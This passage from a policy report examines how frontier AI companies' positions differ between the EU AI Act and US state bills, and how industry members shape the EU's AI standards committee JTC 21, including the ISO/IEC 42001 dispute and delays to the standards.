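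The Act may not cover the Hugging Face case, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. In 2023, Microsoft had asked for an exemption for models that are not on the market, so at least one large developer wanted the law to start at release. There is no evidence that Microsoft's request led to the Act's exemption, since lawmakers also wanted to protect ordinary research. California's SB 53, by contrast, also covers models that a company uses only internally.

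Enforcement may remain weak for lack of staff. The AI Office has about 40 people working on AI safety, according to a New York Times report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament who had earlier opposed a broad high-risk label for these systems, complained this autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. An open letter from several advocacy groups noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. If companies expected weak enforcement in 2025, signing would have looked less burdensome to them than the text suggests.

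### The digital omnibus

In July 2025 Mistral and other European companies asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed a "digital omnibus," a package of changes to several digital laws that included a delay to the rules for high-risk AI. Those rules now begin on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, except for AI built into regulated products, where they begin on August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and those bans took effect this week.

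Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compared the omnibus article by article with what large technology companies had requested and concluded that the companies had shaped it. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* (2026) includes their analysis among its allegations, and the Centre invited Google, Meta, Microsoft and several trade associations to respond to the groups' claims about their lobbying. As with Anthropic's filing on the US AI Action Plan, a match between a request and a policy is weak evidence of influence. The Commission had its own concerns about competitiveness, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were late.

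The omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare. It therefore mainly helps companies that build or use AI for purposes such as hiring and credit. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also sell such tools, but the duties most relevant to catastrophic risk began on time. Either the frontier developers did not push hard against those duties in 2025, or the Commission would not give them up.

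### Britain and proposals for an international body

Britain has relied mostly on voluntary agreements. Its AI Security Institute tests models that developers choose to share, and OpenAI lists this work among its safety efforts. The clearest written request to the British government came in 2025, when OpenAI answered a consultation by asking for a broad exception that would let developers train on copyrighted works. It had similarly asked Washington to treat such training as fair use. Neither the testing agreements nor the copyright request shows what binding safety rules OpenAI would accept in Britain.

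International proposals also leave open whether companies would accept any duties. Finland and Norway led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries signed and the EU backed, and Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. In 2026 Altman proposed an international forum led by the US, whose government opposes international regulation of AI and whose president has called existential risk from AI a "hoax." A company can support a forum without accepting a duty, so the useful evidence will come from companies' positions on what the body could require and who could enforce it.

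### The same duty in Europe and the United States

Outside evaluation is the best duty to compare, because the Code contains it and Massachusetts has proposed it.

| Company | In Europe | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed the Code | Opposed the Massachusetts requirement and wants federal assessments |
| Anthropic | Signed the Code | Supported the Massachusetts requirement; its federal draft lets evaluators certify themselves |
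| Google | Opposed a top tier with outside auditors in 2023; signed the Code in 2025 | Opposed the Massachusetts requirement |
| Microsoft | Asked to remove independent experts in 2023; signed the Code in 2025 | No known position on Massachusetts; opposed SB 1047, which required outside audits |
| Meta | Refused to sign | No known position on Massachusetts; opposed SB 1047 |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter | No known position on Massachusetts; Musk cautiously supported SB 1047 |

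Companies accept duties in Brussels that they oppose at home, possibly because European law already binds them, while opposition could still defeat a bill in Boston. If this is right, companies are likely to oppose a duty before it becomes law and cooperate afterward.

Google and Microsoft fit this pattern well, since both resisted outside checks while the Act could still be amended and signed the Code after the Act passed. OpenAI similarly asked for relief from US state bills in March 2025, then praised the California and New York laws in 2026. But Meta was bound by the same Act as Google and Microsoft and refused to sign, so a binding law does not guarantee cooperation. Anthropic's position does not need this explanation, because it supported outside evaluation in Massachusetts when nothing required it to.

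The explanation also does not account for why OpenAI and Google opposed the Massachusetts requirement. A company that already pays outside evaluators to satisfy the Code should find the requirement cheaper to meet, since some of the same tests could serve both. The most likely reason for their opposition is that the two rules differ in who sees the results. Under the Code, a developer sends its findings to the AI Office and publishes a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. In Massachusetts, the evaluator would have to publish its verdict. The companies may be willing to show an outsider's criticism to a regulator but not to customers, investors and courts.

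Their signatures weaken two arguments they made in Massachusetts. Google objected there that no testing standards existed, yet a year earlier it had agreed to use outside evaluators in Europe, where the standards were no more settled. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle assessment because it had the expertise, yet OpenAI accepted supervision by an AI Office that has about 40 safety staff and no access to American classified information. OpenAI can still argue for uniformity, on the grounds that one regulator for 27 countries is simpler than 50 state regulators.

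What companies do in Europe also reveals little about their views on the power to block a model. The Commission can restrict or recall a model without first asking a judge, whereas Anthropic's October draft for Congress would require the government to win in court first. Anthropic signed the Code, but the power comes from the Act and applies equally to Meta, which didn't sign. A developer that objects to the power can only lobby to change the Act, challenge a decision in the EU's courts or stop selling in Europe, as Altman briefly threatened to do in 2023.

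## Who sits on standards committees

The Code of Practice covers general-purpose models, but for AI used in hiring, credit and other high-risk areas, the EU left the details to private standards committees. Their members include employees of the companies that will have to comply. Microsoft has the most visible seats of any frontier developer, but the committees' rules keep most of what its representatives argue for out of public view.

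### From a legal duty to a technical standard

The AI Act requires the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions with a high-risk system to be "acceptable," but it does not say how much risk that is. EU product safety law has worked this way since 1985. Legislators state the essential requirements, and standards bodies fill in the technical details. For high-risk AI, this process has five steps.

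| Step | Who acts | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The European Commission lists the subjects it wants covered | The request |
| Drafting | Experts in a committee's working groups | No minutes, and no list of the experts' employers |
| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country can comment through its national standards body | The draft, for a limited time |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | The adopted standard |
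| Review and citation | The Commission | A decision in the EU's Official Journal |

The last step gives the standard its legal force. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company following a cited standard gains a "presumption of conformity," which means regulators must treat it as complying with the matching part of the law unless they can prove otherwise. A company may instead demonstrate compliance in its own way, but that costs more and is riskier.

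Two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, are developing the AI Act standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission asked them to cover ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

The draft standard on risk management requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels," according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, a project page from Germany's national standards body. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could therefore decide to tolerate wrongly rejecting 4% of qualified older applicants and 2% of younger ones. If the standard passes in this form and the company follows it, a regulator who finds the gap too wide will have to prove that the law required better. Legislators left the committee to set acceptable levels, but its draft lets each company choose its own.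 California's SB 53 takes the same approach to safety plans.

The draft may still change. A separate standard on bias could narrow the company's choice, and the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards says they should leave no room for arbitrary choices.

### Who takes part in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others whom members had named in posts, and checked conference profiles. It found 143 people.

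| Group | Members found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory's headline figure of 55% combines corporations and consultancies. The count is incomplete, because the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 and all 57 missing people worked for corporations or consultancies, the share would be 68%. If none did, it would be 39%. The group saw no reason to think that people who list their membership differ from those who don't. That seems optimistic, since consultants, unlike civil servants, can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee.

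A March 2025 survey of members by a JTC 21 task group appears to contradict this count. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The two counts may describe the same people, classified differently. If consultants called themselves independent, the non-corporate share in the first count rises to 62%. Outsiders cannot check, because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login. Even the Commission has no figures on members' employers, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

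Corporate Europe Observatory found four current Microsoft employees on JTC 21 and one who had recently left the company, as well as at least one current Google employee and two who had recently left. IBM and Huawei had four each, and Amazon had two. Corporate Europe Observatory names nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Those companies may have had no one there, or their people may not have mentioned it online. They also had less reason to attend, because JTC 21's current standards cover high-risk systems and not the general-purpose models they mainly build.

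### National delegations and drafters

Headcounts understate the influence of a company with offices in many countries. National standards bodies vote, and each forms its position in its own "mirror committee." A company can join the national body in every country where it has a branch, whereas a small German firm will usually join only Germany's. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had heard similar opinions from members for seven countries, then realized that "they all have the same line manager."

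The few national bodies that publish their membership show a similar mix. Industry accounts for more than half of the members of the French AI committee and 30 of the 52 on the Dutch one. Britain still takes part in European standards work, and its committee has 89 members, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. Two of the 89 are from civil society.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. In February 2024 the company hosted a JTC 21 plenary in its Dublin office. Heads of delegation must present the position agreed at home, so they have no personal vote but can influence how firmly the delegation argues.

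With consultants, it is harder to tell which company they represent than with employees, because they do not have to name their clients. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suspected that large companies also pay consultants to sit on national committees in countries where the companies have no office. If that is right, the count of 54 corporate members is too low, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

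Committee members who write the drafts have more influence than those who only attend. An official on one national AI committee estimated that twenty people follow the work and at most five write it. Companies can spare staff to write drafts, and they often have internal policies that can serve as a first version. However, Small Business Standards, an EU-funded group for smaller firms, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU also pays consumer, environmental and trade union groups to take part in standards work, though they cannot vote. The trade union group receives about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including AI.

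### Presence without positions

A company's letter on a bill shows what it asked for, but there is no comparable public record of what JTC 21's members ask for. The committee's code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identities or employers when using information from outside the official minutes, and CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the organization. Attendance alone doesn't show what a company wants, since companies seeking strict standards and those seeking weak ones would send engineers to the same meetings.

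Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to finished standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that the ruling did not cover drafts, agendas or minutes, and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, Anjinho pointed out that the court had taken no position on those documents. In her decision of November 25, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open.

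The public enquiry is the main opening for people outside the committees. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a German enquiry on the risk management draft from September 11 to November 11, 2026. If a company published its comments on that draft, outsiders could compare them with its letters about bills.

### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

One dispute that did become public, at least in outline, concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI. An expert who sat on both the European and international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for the EU to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and also edited the matching item at JTC 21.

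The trouble was that "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organization, while the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a bank's credit model wrongly turns down 1,000 applicants, which the bank expects to cost it €200,000 in lost business and complaints. If fixing the model would cost €500,000, a bank managing only its own risk would leave it alone. Under the AI Act, the harm to the applicants counts too.

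The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable. After a dispute that took more than a year, JTC 21 went through it line by line, kept what fitted and wrote the rest itself. If the expert's account is accurate, the companies with the most seats lost on the main point, which weakens the claim that they control the committee. Their motive for backing the international standard is less clear, because a company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 worldwide would save money if Europe accepted it, however strict or lax it was.

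### The international committee, NIST and the Frontier Model Forum

The committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001. In January 2025 a Huawei executive chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. European standards bodies have agreed to prioritize international standards that meet EU needs, and more than a third of JTC 21's drafts at that time were highly similar to international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory identified an editor for seven of those international texts. Six of the seven editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft. EU-funded civil society groups have no automatic right to attend SC 42 meetings.

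SC 42's work overlaps with the duties in American frontier laws. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, counts 44 published standards and 48 in development. Drafts cover AI testing, risks in generative AI and the data an AI incident report should contain. A 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for organizations that audit AI management systems. It does not cover frontier safety plans, but legislators could adapt it to answer the trade associations' objections to the Illinois audit.

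In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, publishes voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework came out in 2023 after public workshops and comments, so its development is easier to trace than that of JTC 21's drafts. Voluntary guidance can acquire legal weight. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which legislators later replaced, named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging a company's risk management. NIST's AI safety consortium, launched in 2024, published a list of more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

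The Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers fund, has a more direct interest in frontier safety. It publishes reports on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities and writing safety frameworks. These reports could count among the "industry-consensus best practices" that SB 53 mentions, even though the Forum is not an official standards body. A developer could therefore cite a Forum report that its own staff helped write. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the federal official writing minimum requirements for safety plans could borrow from the same reports.

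Forum reports may still be good guidance, since the members run more of these tests than anyone else. But like the Forum's joint filings, they show little about any one member's preferences.

### Expertise or politics

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that standards need highly technical knowledge and that companies will be their main users. It rejected the complaint's proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules of its own expert groups, because they would bar companies that sell AI systems from taking part. That is a fair objection to a ban, but members' employers and clients could still be published without excluding any expert.

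Critics answer that many of the questions committees face are not technical. An engineer can say how to log a system's decisions or measure its error rate, but that expertise does not settle how much unequal treatment of job applicants is acceptable. According to *Standardised bias?*, an article on the EU's standards bodies, a committee can either settle such questions itself, arguably without the legitimacy to do so, or seek a consensus that may be impossible among people whose interests differ.

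JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to regulate process instead of outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. He also said that many participants preferred standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. His remarks are stronger evidence than the headcounts, because he saw the debates firsthand and had no obvious reason to embarrass his own committee.

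Each account is right about a different part of the work. Companies have expertise that is hard to replace when writing a test, but it gives them no special claim to set the pass mark. The risk management draft lets each company choose its own pass mark instead of having companies vote on one, which is hardly better for the people affected.

The Commission can still refuse to cite a standard, and its refusal of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that its review is more than a formality. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems with their scope and level of detail. After a standard is cited, member states and the European Parliament can also object to it.

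### What the delay has changed

The committee's slow pace has already affected the law. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The missing standards were one stated reason for postponing the high-risk rules in the digital omnibus, which gave systems used in areas such as hiring and credit an extra 16 months without binding duties.

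Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had deliberately delayed the work, but the evidence for this is thin. Companies gain from a delay whatever its cause, and JTC 21 had a hard task because the EU had never before used such standards to protect fundamental rights.

The effort to finish delayed standards faster has narrowed participation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If national bodies support a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and defer comments to the next edition. The standard may therefore take effect with a loophole that a consumer group found during the enquiry.

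One standard, on quality management, has finished the whole process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and the standard gained legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month.

The Commission can write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate, though it said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so for AI. In October it proposed faster procedures for all European standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the plan would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, and let other standards organizations contribute. The last change could give industry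 groups another way to influence EU law, depending on the conditions attached.

As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the Code of Practice, but following the Code does not give them a presumption of conformity. If the Commission requested standards, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a much stronger reason to seek seats on JTC 21, where the Code and the Frontier Model Forum's reports would be obvious starting points for a draft.
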